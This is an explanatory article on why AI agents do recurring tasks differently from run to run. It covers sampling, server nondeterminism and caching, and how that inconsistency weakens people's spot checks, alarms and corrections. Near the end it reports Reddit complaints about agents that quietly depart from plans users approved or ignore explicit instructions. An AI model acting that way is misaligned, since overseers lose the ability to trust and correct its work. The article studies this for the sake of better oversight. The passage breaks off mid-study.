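# Procedural consistency in AI assistants: doing a recurring task the same way each time

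## What does it mean to do a recurring task the same way?

Procedural consistency is the extent to which an AI assistant follows the same steps and makes the same checks, in the same order, each time it does a recurring task. The issue rarely came up when assistants only answered questions, but people now give them work that recurs every day or every week, such as booking travel, sorting complaints or preparing payments. A person who does such work develops a routine that colleagues come to rely on. An assistant may get a good result every time without having a routine.

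An assistant of this sort is usually called an AI agent, a term without a standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from Anthropic that emphasizes the model's control over how it does the task. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, gives a shorter definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM, or large language model, is a program that produces text. In an agent, some of that text consists of tool calls, which are structured requests to an outside program, for example to search a database or send an email. The surrounding software carries out each request and adds the result to the model's input. The model can then produce another call, and the loop continues until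 the model stops calling tools or reaches a limit.

Delegation means giving an assistant a task and some freedom over how to do it. A run is one complete execution of the task, and its trajectory is the ordered list of actions taken. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking program may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

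### The Friday invoices

Suppose a small firm delegates its supplier invoices. Every Friday the assistant matches the new invoices to purchase orders, flags mismatches and drafts payments, which the bookkeeper approves or rejects. After a few weeks the bookkeeper has come to expect the following routine:

1. Read the invoices that arrived since last Friday.
2. Look up the purchase order for each one.
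3. Search the ledger for an earlier payment of the same invoice.
4. Compare quantities and prices line by line.
5. Flag every invoice that differs from its order by more than 1 percent.
6. Draft payments for the rest and leave them for approval.
7. Write a short report.

This list is the reference procedure, the way of doing the task that the user has approved or come to expect. A departure is a run, or a step in a run, that differs from this procedure. A side effect is a change that an action makes in the world. Drafting a payment has a side effect too, though a mild one as long as somebody has to approve the payment.

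Work like this already appears in tests and product catalogues. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which an agent matches six supplier invoices against purchase orders and goods receipts and posts only those that match in full. The main score depends on which invoices the agent posts and whether its list of discrepancies is exact, so two agents can earn the same score using quite different methods. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) includes a catalogue of business agents. Its invoice-matching agent weighs tolerances, limits, earlier invoices and customer-specific rules, and two competent runs can differ in how they handle each of these.

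### Steps, details and wording

When the bookkeeper says that the assistant "did it differently this week", they could mean any of three things. The assistant may have changed the steps or their order, for example by drafting payments before searching for earlier ones, or by skipping that search. It may have followed the same steps but changed the details, for example by searching for duplicates by supplier name instead of invoice number, or by applying a tolerance of 2 percent. Or it may have changed only the wording of the report.

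Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured the layers separately. Six models, now one or two generations old, did each of 19 office tasks ten times, using simulated tools that always returned the same answer to the same request. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tools averaged 0.87 and the details put into the calls averaged 0.69. The final texts were identical less than 5 percent of the time. Part of the gap between order and details comes from the method, since two runs that call different tools at the same step also score zero for details there. The ranking is still what one would expect, because a request to find Alice's address and write to her leaves little choice of tools but much choice of phrasing.

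The layer in which a difference occurs does not determine how much it matters. In Yagubyan's tasks, most variation in details was harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another, where the lookup ignored capitals. In the invoice task, a changed tolerance is also a change in details, but it affects who gets paid. Reworded reports are mostly a nuisance, but they can mislead a bookkeeper who has learned that "minor discrepancy" means less than 5 euros if a later report uses the phrase for 50 euros.

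Runs can also reach the same decision through different actions, or take the same actions and reach different decisions. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes a record with a negative trade price that an agent handled three times. The agent decided to quarantine the record every time. In the first run, it looked up earlier fixes twice and called the tool that escalates a case to a human. In the other two, it looked up earlier fixes three times and recorded no escalation, so a person waiting for escalations would have heard about the problem in only one of the three runs. In three cases from another task, a model called the same tools in the same order every time, but the recorded decisions still changed.

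### The same as what?

Sameness also depends on which two runs one compares. The strictest comparison gives the assistant the same input twice. The bookkeeper could restore the ledger to its state last Friday morning and run the task again on that day's invoices. She has to restore the ledger because the first run left drafts behind, and a careful assistant would find them and decline to draft the payments again. Khatchadourian also distinguishes between rerunning an agent against live tools, whose answers may have changed, and rerunning it in a frozen environment. With everything frozen, any difference comes from the assistant and the system that runs it.

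Few users ever repeat identical input. The bookkeeper gets a new case of the same kind, such as next Friday's invoices, from other suppliers and for other amounts. The details have to differ, and the steps may differ too, since only a week with a mismatch needs a flag. The rule should stay the same, but it has branches ("if the quantities differ, flag the invoice"), so somebody has to judge whether two different lists of actions both follow it. This comparison is harder to score than a repeat of identical input, but it is closer to what people mean by a routine.

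When a task recurs months later, the firm's rules, the software or the model itself may have changed, so following the same procedure can produce the wrong result. *TRACE* (2026) describes an agent that handled a $45,000 invoice under a written procedure whose standard route covered anything below $50,000. By then, company policy required the procurement department to review invoices above $25,000. The supplier's record carried a flag for that review, but the procedure did not mention the flag and the agent passed over it. The agent followed its instructions consistently but handled the invoice incorrectly. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue more generally that evidence of reliability expires when the model, the documents or the tools change.

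### What consistency is not

The procurement case shows that consistency is different from correctness. Khatchadourian writes, "A constant wrong answer has perfect agreement." In the same study, one model was run eight times on each of 50 compliance cases and never called a tool. It scored 100 percent for repeating its tool sequence because the sequence was empty every time.

An assistant can also be correct without being consistent, since several routes can lead to a right answer, but the two still interact. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents that both succeed 60 percent of the time. The first always succeeds on the same tasks and always fails on the others, while the second has a 60 percent chance of success on every task. A user can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but can't do the same for the second because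 it is equally likely to fail on any task. This example concerns outcome consistency, meaning how far repeated runs agree in succeeding or failing, and doesn't show whether the agents repeat the same steps.

Determinism is a narrower property, which requires a system to return bit-for-bit identical output whenever it receives identical input. Language models often fail to do this even when the obvious source of randomness is turned off. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each next word, to zero wherever the model allowed it, and results still varied between runs. Zhu and colleagues found that repeats with the same random seed agreed word for word on one machine but diverged between machines with different graphics driver versions.

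Determinism is too strict a standard for a recurring task because it rules out harmless variation. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, count two actions as the same if they call the same tool with equivalent details, whatever the phrasing, which is closer to what a bookkeeper cares about. Determinism is also too weak, because it only guarantees the same output for identical inputs, and the invoices differ every Friday. A fully deterministic assistant could check for duplicates one week and skip the check the next because a supplier's name was longer, as long as it did the same thing again when given each week's invoices a second time.

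Rabanser and colleagues reserve "consistency" for repeated runs under identical conditions. They test robustness to rewording separately, by checking whether an agent does as well when the user writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". This robustness hardly matters if a scheduler starts the invoice run from a stored instruction, as in the scheduled tasks that *SemaClaw* (2026) describes, because the wording never changes. It matters a good deal if the bookkeeper types a fresh request every Friday, and the bookkeeper can't tell whether a change in the result came from the phrasing or from chance.

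### Bias and noise

Why would anyone prefer an assistant that is wrong in the same way every time? The clearest answer comes from research on human judgment. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from their 2021 book *Noise*, split error into bias, which is systematic deviation, and noise, which is random scatter. In Nesterak's interview, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman gives the relation between them:

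mean squared error = bias² + noise²

If e is the error in a single run, bias is the average of e over many runs, written b, and noise is the standard deviation of e. Each error is b plus a remainder, e − b. Squaring this sum and averaging over the runs gives b² plus the average of (e − b)², which is the square of the noise, because the cross term 2b(e − b) averages to zero.

Suppose two assistants draft payment amounts. The first assistant's amounts are always 3 euros too high. The second's are also always off by 3 euros, but at random, too high as often as too low. Someone then subtracts 3 euros from every draft.

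| Assistant | Errors | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error | After subtracting 3 euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | always +3 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Scattered | +3 or −3 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 18 |

Both assistants start with a mean squared error of 9, so the formula by itself doesn't reflect the benefit of consistency, which is that a person can correct the error afterward. Subtracting 3 from every answer eliminates the steady assistant's error but doubles the scattered one's, because its individual errors are now 0 or −6.

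That advantage depends on somebody discovering the 3-euro error, which comparing runs with one another will never reveal. Kahneman and colleagues compare this to looking at a shooting target from behind, where the scatter of the holes is visible but the bull's-eye is not. A single check against the true amount exposes the steady assistant's error, whereas one check on the scattered assistant tells the bookkeeper almost nothing about the next invoice. The scattered assistant's errors can, however, be reduced by averaging, which does nothing for a constant error. The mean of four independent runs has a mean squared error of 9/4, or 2.25. But averaging works only for numbers, not for sequences of steps, and only before the money is paid.

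People are inconsistent too, often more than they think. Kahneman and colleagues report that when software developers estimated the time needed for the same task on two separate days, their estimates differed by 71 percent on average. Most of their work is about organisations with many interchangeable people, such as insurance underwriters, where the same case gets a different answer depending on who handles it. An assistant that starts every run with no memory of the last one is somewhat like such an organisation, because each run is like giving the task to a different, equally qualified person.

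Kahneman defines noise as unwanted variability, so differences that people want, such as those between film reviewers' opinions, don't count as noise. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about a brainstorming assistant, which would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time.

### Consistency as a trait

A script that runs every Friday has perfect procedural consistency as a system property, because nothing in the script can vary. An assistant can also have consistency as a trait, the way a methodical colleague does. It recognises that it is repeating a task and treats the way the task was done before as some reason to do it the same way now. "Recognises" and "treats" describe behaviour here and imply nothing about an inner life.

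An assistant needs a record of earlier runs to recognize a recurring task. Willison points out that the loop gives an agent a short memory, since earlier steps of the same run stay in the model's input, but longer memory requires additional tools. Without last week's report or a note of the procedure, the assistant can't know that it did the task last week. Even with a record, it may have to find the pattern itself. *Recall or Recheck?* (2026) tests this with a request to schedule a work review at the time the user "usually" holds them. The user never states the time, so the assistant has to infer it from past reviews in the calendar, which repeatedly begin at 10:30.

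The word "some" in "some claim" means that the assistant shouldn't merely copy what was done before. *Work Agents* (2026) says an agent should retrieve the relevant earlier decisions and procedures and determine whether they still apply. The agent with the $45,000 invoice failed to do this. The paper also says an agent should know which decisions the user has delegated to it. Precedent matters most when the alternatives are about equally good. Suppose the assistant could group mismatches by supplier or by amount, and the last twelve reports grouped them by supplier. A newcomer might pick either, but an assistant with the trait would group them by supplier because the bookkeeper has learned to read the reports in that form. If grouping by amount seems better, the assistant can propose the change and leave the choice to the bookkeeper.

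An assistant may do a recurring task the same way because it follows how the task was done before, or because the model's defaults lead to the same result each time. One way to distinguish these is to give two copies of an assistant different histories, one of reports grouped by supplier and the other of reports grouped by amount, and ask both for this Friday's report. If they produce the same report, any consistency comes from the model's defaults. If each keeps the grouping used in its history, the earlier reports are influencing how it does the task.

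## Why does the same assistant do the same task differently?

Two copies of an assistant with the same instructions and history can still do a task differently. Some of the variation comes from the model, which picks its words partly at random, and some comes from the machines that run it. The rest comes from open-ended instructions and changes in what the assistant reads. Different people have to fix these causes, since a bookkeeper can make an instruction more specific but can't change how a data centre adds numbers.

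### Sampling

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the model computes a score for every token it knows, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. The software then samples one token, drawing it at random according to these probabilities. Tool calls also consist of tokens, so sampling can change which tool the assistant calls, just as it can change whether the assistant writes "large" or "big" in a report.

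Suppose the assistant can search the ledger by invoice number or by supplier name. One token determines which it uses, and the token for invoice number scores 2 points higher. The probability that the assistant searches by invoice number is then 1 / (1 + exp(−2/T)), which is 88 percent at temperature 1 and 98 percent at temperature 0.5. At temperature 1, two runs make the same choice about 79 percent of the time (0.88² + 0.12²). At temperature zero, the software takes the highest-scoring token instead of sampling.

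Lowering the temperature helps much less when the scores are close. With a gap of 0.1 instead of 2, the model picks the higher-scoring option 52 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 55 percent at 0.5.

The assistant's developer can lower the temperature only if the model's provider allows it, and some no longer do. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any non-default temperature, according to documentation from LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to many providers' models. According to an answer in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, the GPT-5 series' reasoning models, which write out intermediate thinking before they answer, generally accept no sampling settings. The amount of thinking can also vary. Anthropic explains in its migration guide for Fable 5.1 that the model decides when and how much to think.

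A developer can also leave the temperature unchanged and fix the seed, the number the software uses to generate its random draws. The same seed gives the same draws, but these lead to the same tokens only if the scores are also the same.

### Rounding and server load

At temperature zero, the choice of tokens involves no randomness, but the output still varies because the tokens' scores vary slightly. Computers round most numbers to a fixed count of significant digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three digits adds 4 to 1230, gets 1234 and rounds it to 1230. Adding a second 4 gives 1230 again. If the machine adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1230 gives 1238, which rounds to 1240. A language model adds thousands of numbers to compute each score.

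In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He rejects parallel hardware as the explanation for the changing order of additions. Engineers often assumed that because a graphics chip adds on many cores at once, the order depends on which core finishes first. But a chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time, and the operations that a model uses to produce text rarely depend on which core finishes first.

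He traces the variation to batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. When few requests come in, the fastest method is to split each long sum among several cores so that none sits idle, but when many come in, each core can do whole sums by itself. The two methods round at different points, so the bookkeeper's request gets slightly different scores depending on how many other people are using the service. The server would give the same answers again if all its users sent the same requests at the same times, but no single user can arrange that.

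Horace He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

To fix this, He rewrote the three operations that involve long sums so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch. In one of them, for example, the usual method divides 1,000 entries evenly among the free cores, while the new version always cuts them into pieces of 256, whatever the load. With these changes, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new versions are slower, however. A smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26 to answer 1,000 requests, about 60 percent longer.

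Engineers have since reduced that slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a slowdown of 34 percent for a deterministic mode in SGLang, a program for running models on servers. However, the slowdown depends heavily on the workload. In *Detent* (2026), Xin, Feng and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token on larger models spread over several chips. Their own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time. They also found that, without any fix, a change in load alone altered SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5 percent.

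Only the server's operator can make this change. In vLLM it is a single setting, which the developers still label as beta. vLLM's documentation, *Batch Invariance*, includes an example at temperature 0.7 with a fixed seed, so even sampled output repeats with the setting on. The setting doesn't yet work equally well for every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared scores bit for bit while varying the batch, the caching and how the server split up the text. In vLLM's deterministic mode, Llama 3.1 8B matched in every comparison. Gemma 3 4B, which isn't on vLLM's list of tested models, showed mismatches in every category. These tests are stricter than a user needs, because a mismatch in the scores changes the text only if it changes which token scores highest.

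### Cached work

Servers also save time with prefix caching, which stores the model's intermediate results for text it has already processed and reuses them when the same text is sent again. An agent sends its whole transcript back to the model at every step, so most of its input has already been processed. A fresh computation may add the same numbers in a different order, so the model's scores can depend on whether the results were cached.

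Patodiya's *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measures how often caching changes an agent's run. The test used 80 tasks with simulated tools, and ran them at temperature zero, one request at a time, to rule out variation from sampling and batch size. With caching off, repeated runs matched token for token in all ten combinations of model, serving software and number format. With caching on, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, diverged from its uncached run in 37.4 percent of the tasks. The figure rose to 82.5 percent after quantisation, which saves memory by storing the model's weights in about four bits each instead of 16. When Patodiya converted the four-bit weights back to 16-bit numbers and ran them with ordinary arithmetic, divergence fell to 33.4 percent. The increase therefore came mostly from the arithmetic that servers use for quantised weights, rather than from the precision the weights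 had lost.

These percentages compare cached runs with uncached ones, and a reworded sentence counts as much as a changed tool call. A person who repeats a task cares more about whether two cached runs agree, and that depended on what the server had done in between. By default, the serving program llama.cpp keeps a second store of whole past conversations. With this store on, 31 of the 80 tasks changed when the four-bit model repeated them, and with it off only one did. When Patodiya restored the cache to the same state before each run, the variation disappeared. The request and the cache together fully determined the server's output, so a user, who controls only the request, could send the same one twice and get different results.

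Caching changed whether some answers were right, but it didn't make answers worse on average. In 1,300 answers to mathematics problems, 20 changed between right and wrong, and the cached version was right in 13 of those. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same pattern. Caching changed the text on 34 to 47 percent of prompts, and it turned 1.1 to 2.0 percent of answers from right to wrong and a similar number from wrong to right.

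Again, only whoever runs the server can fix this. In Patodiya's test, turning off llama.cpp's second store made requests 5 percent slower, while turning off prefix caching altogether made them take three times as long. Patodiya tested models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on a single consumer graphics card, so the slowdowns may be quite different for the large models most people use over the internet.

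### Small differences over many steps

The more steps a task has, the less likely an assistant is to do all of them the usual way. If it makes the usual choice 95 percent of the time at each step, it will follow the whole usual path in 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, of ten-step runs, and in about 36 percent of twenty-step runs. To follow that path in 95 percent of ten-step runs, it would have to make the usual choice about 99.5 percent of the time at each step. The calculation doesn't require the steps to be independent, as long as 95 percent is the chance of the usual choice when all the earlier steps went as usual.

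The formula covers only the path up to the first departure. After that, a changed tool call returns a different result, so the two runs are working from different inputs. The same happens within a single text, as the Feynman experiment showed. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares two 16-bit number formats at temperature zero. A single changed token typically altered the rest of the answer, and in one case the two answers differed in length by 236 tokens.

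Patodiya's figures give a rough check on the arithmetic. At 16 bits, caching changed the response to 3.5 percent of single requests. At that rate, ten requests in a row would produce at least one change 30 percent of the time, and the observed rate for tasks of about ten requests was 37.4 percent. The single requests were mathematics problems and the longer tasks used tools, so a close match would have been partly luck. In the longer tasks, the first change typically came within the first four requests, so it could affect several later ones.

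Nobody can remove this multiplication, but the assistant's designer can reduce the number of steps it applies to by having ordinary software make some of the decisions.

### Instructions that leave choices open

An instruction such as "check for duplicates" leaves several options with similar scores, without adding any randomness itself. A random draw or a rounding difference then decides among them. In the ledger example, searching by invoice number led by 2 points. If the bookkeeper writes "search by invoice number" and the lead grows to 6, the assistant chooses that search 99.8 percent of the time at temperature 1, up from 88 percent.

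Rounding differences also rarely change a clear choice. Patodiya measured how often caching changed the four-bit model's top token, depending on the size of that token's lead. Caching changed the token in 19 of 42 cases where the lead was below 0.1 points, 4 of 629 where it was between 1 and 3 points, and none of 8,038 where it was above 3 points. These numbers don't carry over directly to decisions about procedure, which usually span several tokens, but an instruction that settles a choice ought to protect it from both kinds of variation.

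More capable models don't necessarily settle on one method when the task leaves the method open. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) gives models research tasks in which they put items in order, such as ranking underwater adhesives by strength. A configuration named Astra Max did 29 of these tasks five times each. Counting each family of methods once per task, it used 129 in at least one repeat but only 49 in all five. It put none of the 45 groups of ten or more items in the same order all five times. The variation in order is less surprising than the variation in methods, because a long list offers many chances for items to swap places.

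Users can do more about this cause than any other, since they write the instructions, but they have to know which choices those instructions leave open. The bookkeeper may never have thought of "check for duplicates" as ambiguous, because she always searches by invoice number herself.

### Memory, earlier conversation and changed data

Even when the task is the same, the model's input changes more than users tend to notice. The input includes everything the surrounding software gives the model: the request, earlier messages in the same conversation, saved notes about the user and the results of every tool call. Saved records can help an assistant recognise a routine, but they can also lead it to depart from that routine. If the bookkeeper complained last Tuesday about a supplier who overcharged her, and the software saved a note of it, the assistant may examine that supplier's invoices more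 closely on Friday.

The same request can produce different results because the data has changed. *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (2026) describes a program that looks for fake shopping sites through a search service whose results vary with the date and time. The researchers repeated their runs with the same keywords, classifier and settings, changing only the start time. The better of their two methods outperformed the other by a factor of 6.7 or 8.3, depending on which two runs they compared. The program uses a conventional classifier, so language model sampling did not cause the difference.

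A user can start a new conversation so that earlier messages don't influence the assistant, and can read and delete saved notes if the software shows them. A developer can freeze the data for a test, but in live work the assistant needs current data, such as new invoices, to be useful. The provider may also replace the model, and the user may not see that change.

### A deployed assistant, ten times over

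Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, looked for where runs start to differ in a system that people use. The system, at the software company Adobe, answers questions about products by searching their documentation. It decides what to search for, how many searches to make and when to stop. The researchers asked it 739 questions, ten times each, with the same model, tools, documents and settings. For each question, they knew a page that contained the answer, and they recorded whether each run found that page.

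The system found the right page in at least one of its ten runs for 69.4 percent of the questions, and in all ten for 50.9 percent. The average over single runs was 61.5 percent. For the other 18.5 percent of questions, it found the page in some runs but not others, and the averages imply that a run on one of these questions succeeded about 57 percent of the time. Testing such a question once would therefore show little about what the next user would get. Finding the right page is an imperfect measure, since a run could also answer correctly from another page.

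The researchers then compared the answers to each question in pairs, 45 per question. Another language model judged whether the two answers in each pair meant the same thing. In 8,092 pairs, roughly a quarter, they did not. For these pairs, the researchers looked for the first step where the two runs differed.

| Where the runs first differed | Share of differing pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% | A question about deleting labels led to different collections |
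| Searches | 43.9% | One run made four searches at once, another made three |
| Reasoning | 17.0% | One run wrote a short note on what to do, another skipped it |
| Number of steps | 12.2% | One run searched before answering, another answered at once |
| Final text only | 18.0% | "Cannot be reset" in one answer, "can be reset, with caution" in another |
| Other | 3.0% | |

The number of searches in the first round alone accounted for 20.1 percent of the differing pairs. Nobody had settled that number, and the system could reasonably make three searches or four. The runs also tended to search more than they needed to, and 89.8 percent of those that found the right page kept searching afterwards.

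The table shows where two runs first differed, but not whether that difference changed the answer. Gupta and colleagues excluded pairs with equivalent answers before looking for differences. If those pairs differed in their number of searches just as often, the number of searches would explain little about why answers differed. The shares also depend on the thresholds for counting two searches as different, and the researchers tried only one set. They attribute the variation mainly to sampling but note that the servers may have contributed.

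For comparison, Gupta and colleagues ran a simpler system that searches once and then answers. It found the right page just as often, in 61.8 percent of runs. The freer system's answers were more complete (97.0 against 74.4 percent), but the documents supported a smaller share of its claims (82.9 against 95.7 percent). A language model gave these scores, and the researchers didn't check them against human judgments. They suggest letting a fixed rule set the number of searches for each question, which a designer could do without changing the model, but they haven't tested whether the answers would then agree more often. Such a rule couldn't help with the 185 pairs of runs that followed the same search path but stated contradictory facts.

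## How does inconsistency weaken people's oversight of delegated work?

A person who delegates a recurring task usually remains responsible for the result. The bookkeeper no longer matches the invoices herself, but she approves the payments and has to explain any that go wrong. She can't redo all of the assistant's work, or delegating it would save her no effort. So she inspects a few runs closely, watches the others for anything unusual, looks for the cause when a payment goes wrong, and corrects the assistant. In each case she uses what she knows about some runs to judge others, which works only to the extent that the runs are alike.

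Experienced users rely a good deal on such resemblance. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who use coding agents, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers set limits before the agent starts, plan the work with it, watch it run and review the result. They also take shortcuts, such as treating code as correct once it passes its tests. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite another shortcut from the same interviews, trusting an agent's plan to show what it will do. Reading the plan is faster than reading the full record of the agent's actions, but it is a good substitute only if the agent follows the plan.

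### Spot checks

Suppose the assistant sometimes skips the search for an earlier payment of the same invoice. Let q be the share of runs with this fault and n the number of runs the bookkeeper checks. A single run is free of the fault with probability 1 − q. If she picks runs at random and the faults occur independently, all n are free of it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so her chance of seeing the fault at least once is

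1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the fault is in every run, q is 1 and she sees it at the first check. If it is in 5 percent of runs, she has a 95 percent chance of seeing it within n checks when 0.95ⁿ = 0.05. That gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, which rounds up to 59 checks. With one run a week, she would have to check every run for more than a year.

| Share of runs with the fault | Checks for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 20 checks |
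|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 20% | 14 | 99% |
| 5% | 59 | 64% |
| 1% | 299 | 18% |

Twenty clean checks rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only fault rates above about 14 percent. If 14 percent of runs had the fault, all 20 checks would still come out clean about 5 percent of the time. An assistant that skips the search one week in ten could still pass all 20.

A rare fault takes longer to catch, but this is partly offset by the smaller harm it does each week. Suppose the bookkeeper checks a random tenth of the weekly runs. On average, she catches the tenth faulty run, whatever the fault rate. If every run is faulty, that takes ten weeks on average. If 5 percent are faulty, it takes 200 weeks, or nearly four years. The rare fault does no more damage before she finds it, but for years she can't tell whether the assistant is sound.

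A consistent assistant can also have a fault that appears only in certain cases. If it mishandles every credit note, for example, a check in a week without credit notes won't reveal the fault. The bookkeeper should therefore check each kind of case. One check per kind is enough if the assistant treats all cases of that kind alike. If it instead mishandles 5 percent of credit notes at random, she needs to check 59 credit notes to have a 95 percent chance of finding an error.

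She also learns more from the trajectory than from the finished payments. Skipping the search does no harm until a duplicate invoice arrives. If one arrives every 20 weeks, an assistant that never searches will still produce correct payments in 19 weeks out of 20, but any one of its trajectories would show that the search is missing. She can only rely on the trajectory she reads if it is typical of the rest.

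### Noticing that something is off

People also notice trouble without looking for it. A bookkeeper who knows the routine may wonder why the assistant finished in two minutes instead of ten. Software can also compare each run with the reference procedure and raise an alarm when they differ. The alarm is less useful if sound runs often differ from the procedure too.

Suppose 3 runs in 100 have a real fault, and all 3 depart from the usual steps. If 30 percent of the 97 sound runs also depart, the software raises about 29 false alarms along with the 3 real ones, and an alarm is right 9 percent of the time. If only 5 percent of the sound runs depart, there are about 5 false alarms, and an alarm is right 38 percent of the time. The general formula, where f is the share of faulty runs and d the share of sound runs that depart, is

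share of alarms that are right = f / (f + d(1 − f))

The assistant is equally faulty in both cases, but to find 3 faults the bookkeeper has to look into about 32 alarms in the first case and about 8 in the second. False alarms also tend to slow people's reactions to later warnings from the same system, according to *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on when people rely on automated systems.

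A developer could narrow the alarm so that it ignores a reworded search and reacts only to a missing one. That removes many false alarms, but somebody has to decide in advance which departures matter, and the alarm will miss any fault they didn't think of. This kind of alarm also can't catch a fault in the procedure itself. The agent that skipped the procurement review for a $45,000 invoice was following its instructions, so it would not have triggered the alarm. The calculation above assumes that every faulty run departs from the procedure, so it overstates how many faults the alarm would catch.

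### Finding the cause of a failure

Suppose a supplier reports that the firm paid the same invoice twice. The record of the assistant's steps shows that it searched for earlier payments by supplier name and found nothing. The bookkeeper now knows where the run went wrong but not why the assistant searched by name that week. To find out, she or a developer has to restore the ledger, change one thing, such as a saved note about the supplier, and run the task again to see whether the failure goes away.

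That test works only if the failure comes back when nothing has changed. If it comes back every time, a single clean run after she removes the note is good evidence that the note was the cause. If it comes back in only 5 percent of runs, she will need 20 runs on average just to see it again. After removing the note, she would need 59 clean runs in a row to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure has become less frequent. Few people will do that for one double payment, so they settle for a plausible explanation.

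The cause of an error may also lie in an earlier run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter long tasks, describes "contamination", in which an agent keeps a wrong result and uses it again later. An assistant might save the wrong account number for a supplier in March and pay into that account in May, though every step of the May run looks normal. The study also uses the term "observability debt" for records that leave out which steps depended on which others, so nobody can trace the May payment back to March.

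More detailed records help only if people can read them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual display, a long list of steps with summaries in between, participants missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. A reader who knows the routine might do better because she could skip the steps that match last week's run, but the researchers tested the new display on question-answering tasks rather than a routine.

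### Corrections

When the bookkeeper finds a mistake, she will probably change the instructions. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users how they would deal with failures by AI agents. Changes to the instructions made up 36 percent of the longer-term remedies, more than any other kind. Other remedies included restricting what the agent may do without asking and checking its work by hand.

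A correction may not help on the next run if the assistant does the task differently. Suppose a bookkeeper tells it to search by invoice number, not by supplier name. That instruction has no effect in a week when the assistant skips the search. She then tells it never to skip the search, and the week after that it searches properly but ignores what it finds. Each correction may be sound, and a specific instruction does make the usual choice more likely, but she is correcting one variation at a time without knowing how many there are.

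She also has trouble telling whether a correction worked. If the assistant made the mistake every week and stops after she changes the instructions, she can be fairly sure that the change helped. If it made the mistake in only 5 percent of runs, the next run had a 95 percent chance of being correct anyway. She would need about 435 runs with each version of the instructions to show that a new version had cut the fault rate from 10 to 5 percent, by the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent risk of a false positive and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect). With fewer runs, she may keep instructions that do nothing or discard ones that help.

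Users complain when agents don't do what was agreed. Mittal and colleagues also used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, and found 6,623 reports of agents carrying out a task in a way the user didn't expect. In 11.5 percent of these, the agent departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. In another 13 percent, it ignored an explicit instruction. The researchers paraphrased one user's complaint as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." Problems of this broad kind fell from 31 to 21 percent of reports between January 2025 and June 2026.

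These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents fail. How often a type of failure came up on Reddit was almost uncorrelated with how many of the 73 users had experienced it. The complaints are also about agents departing from a plan or instruction within one run, rather than differences between runs. Still, a person who approved the plan but didn't read the trajectory might not know that the agent had departed from it.

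### Can people learn when an assistant errs?

Over time, an overseer forms a mental model of what the assistant does well and where it goes wrong. The bookkeeper might learn that the assistant is reliable except with credit notes, and check only those. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether people can learn such patterns when the errors are partly random.

They built a game around a simulated AI adviser called Marvin and hired 25 online workers for each version. They dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying. Objects moved along an assembly line, and Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. A worker who accepted the recommendation earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. The worker could instead press a button that gave the correct answer but earned nothing. The rule for which objects were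 defective was arbitrary, so workers could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

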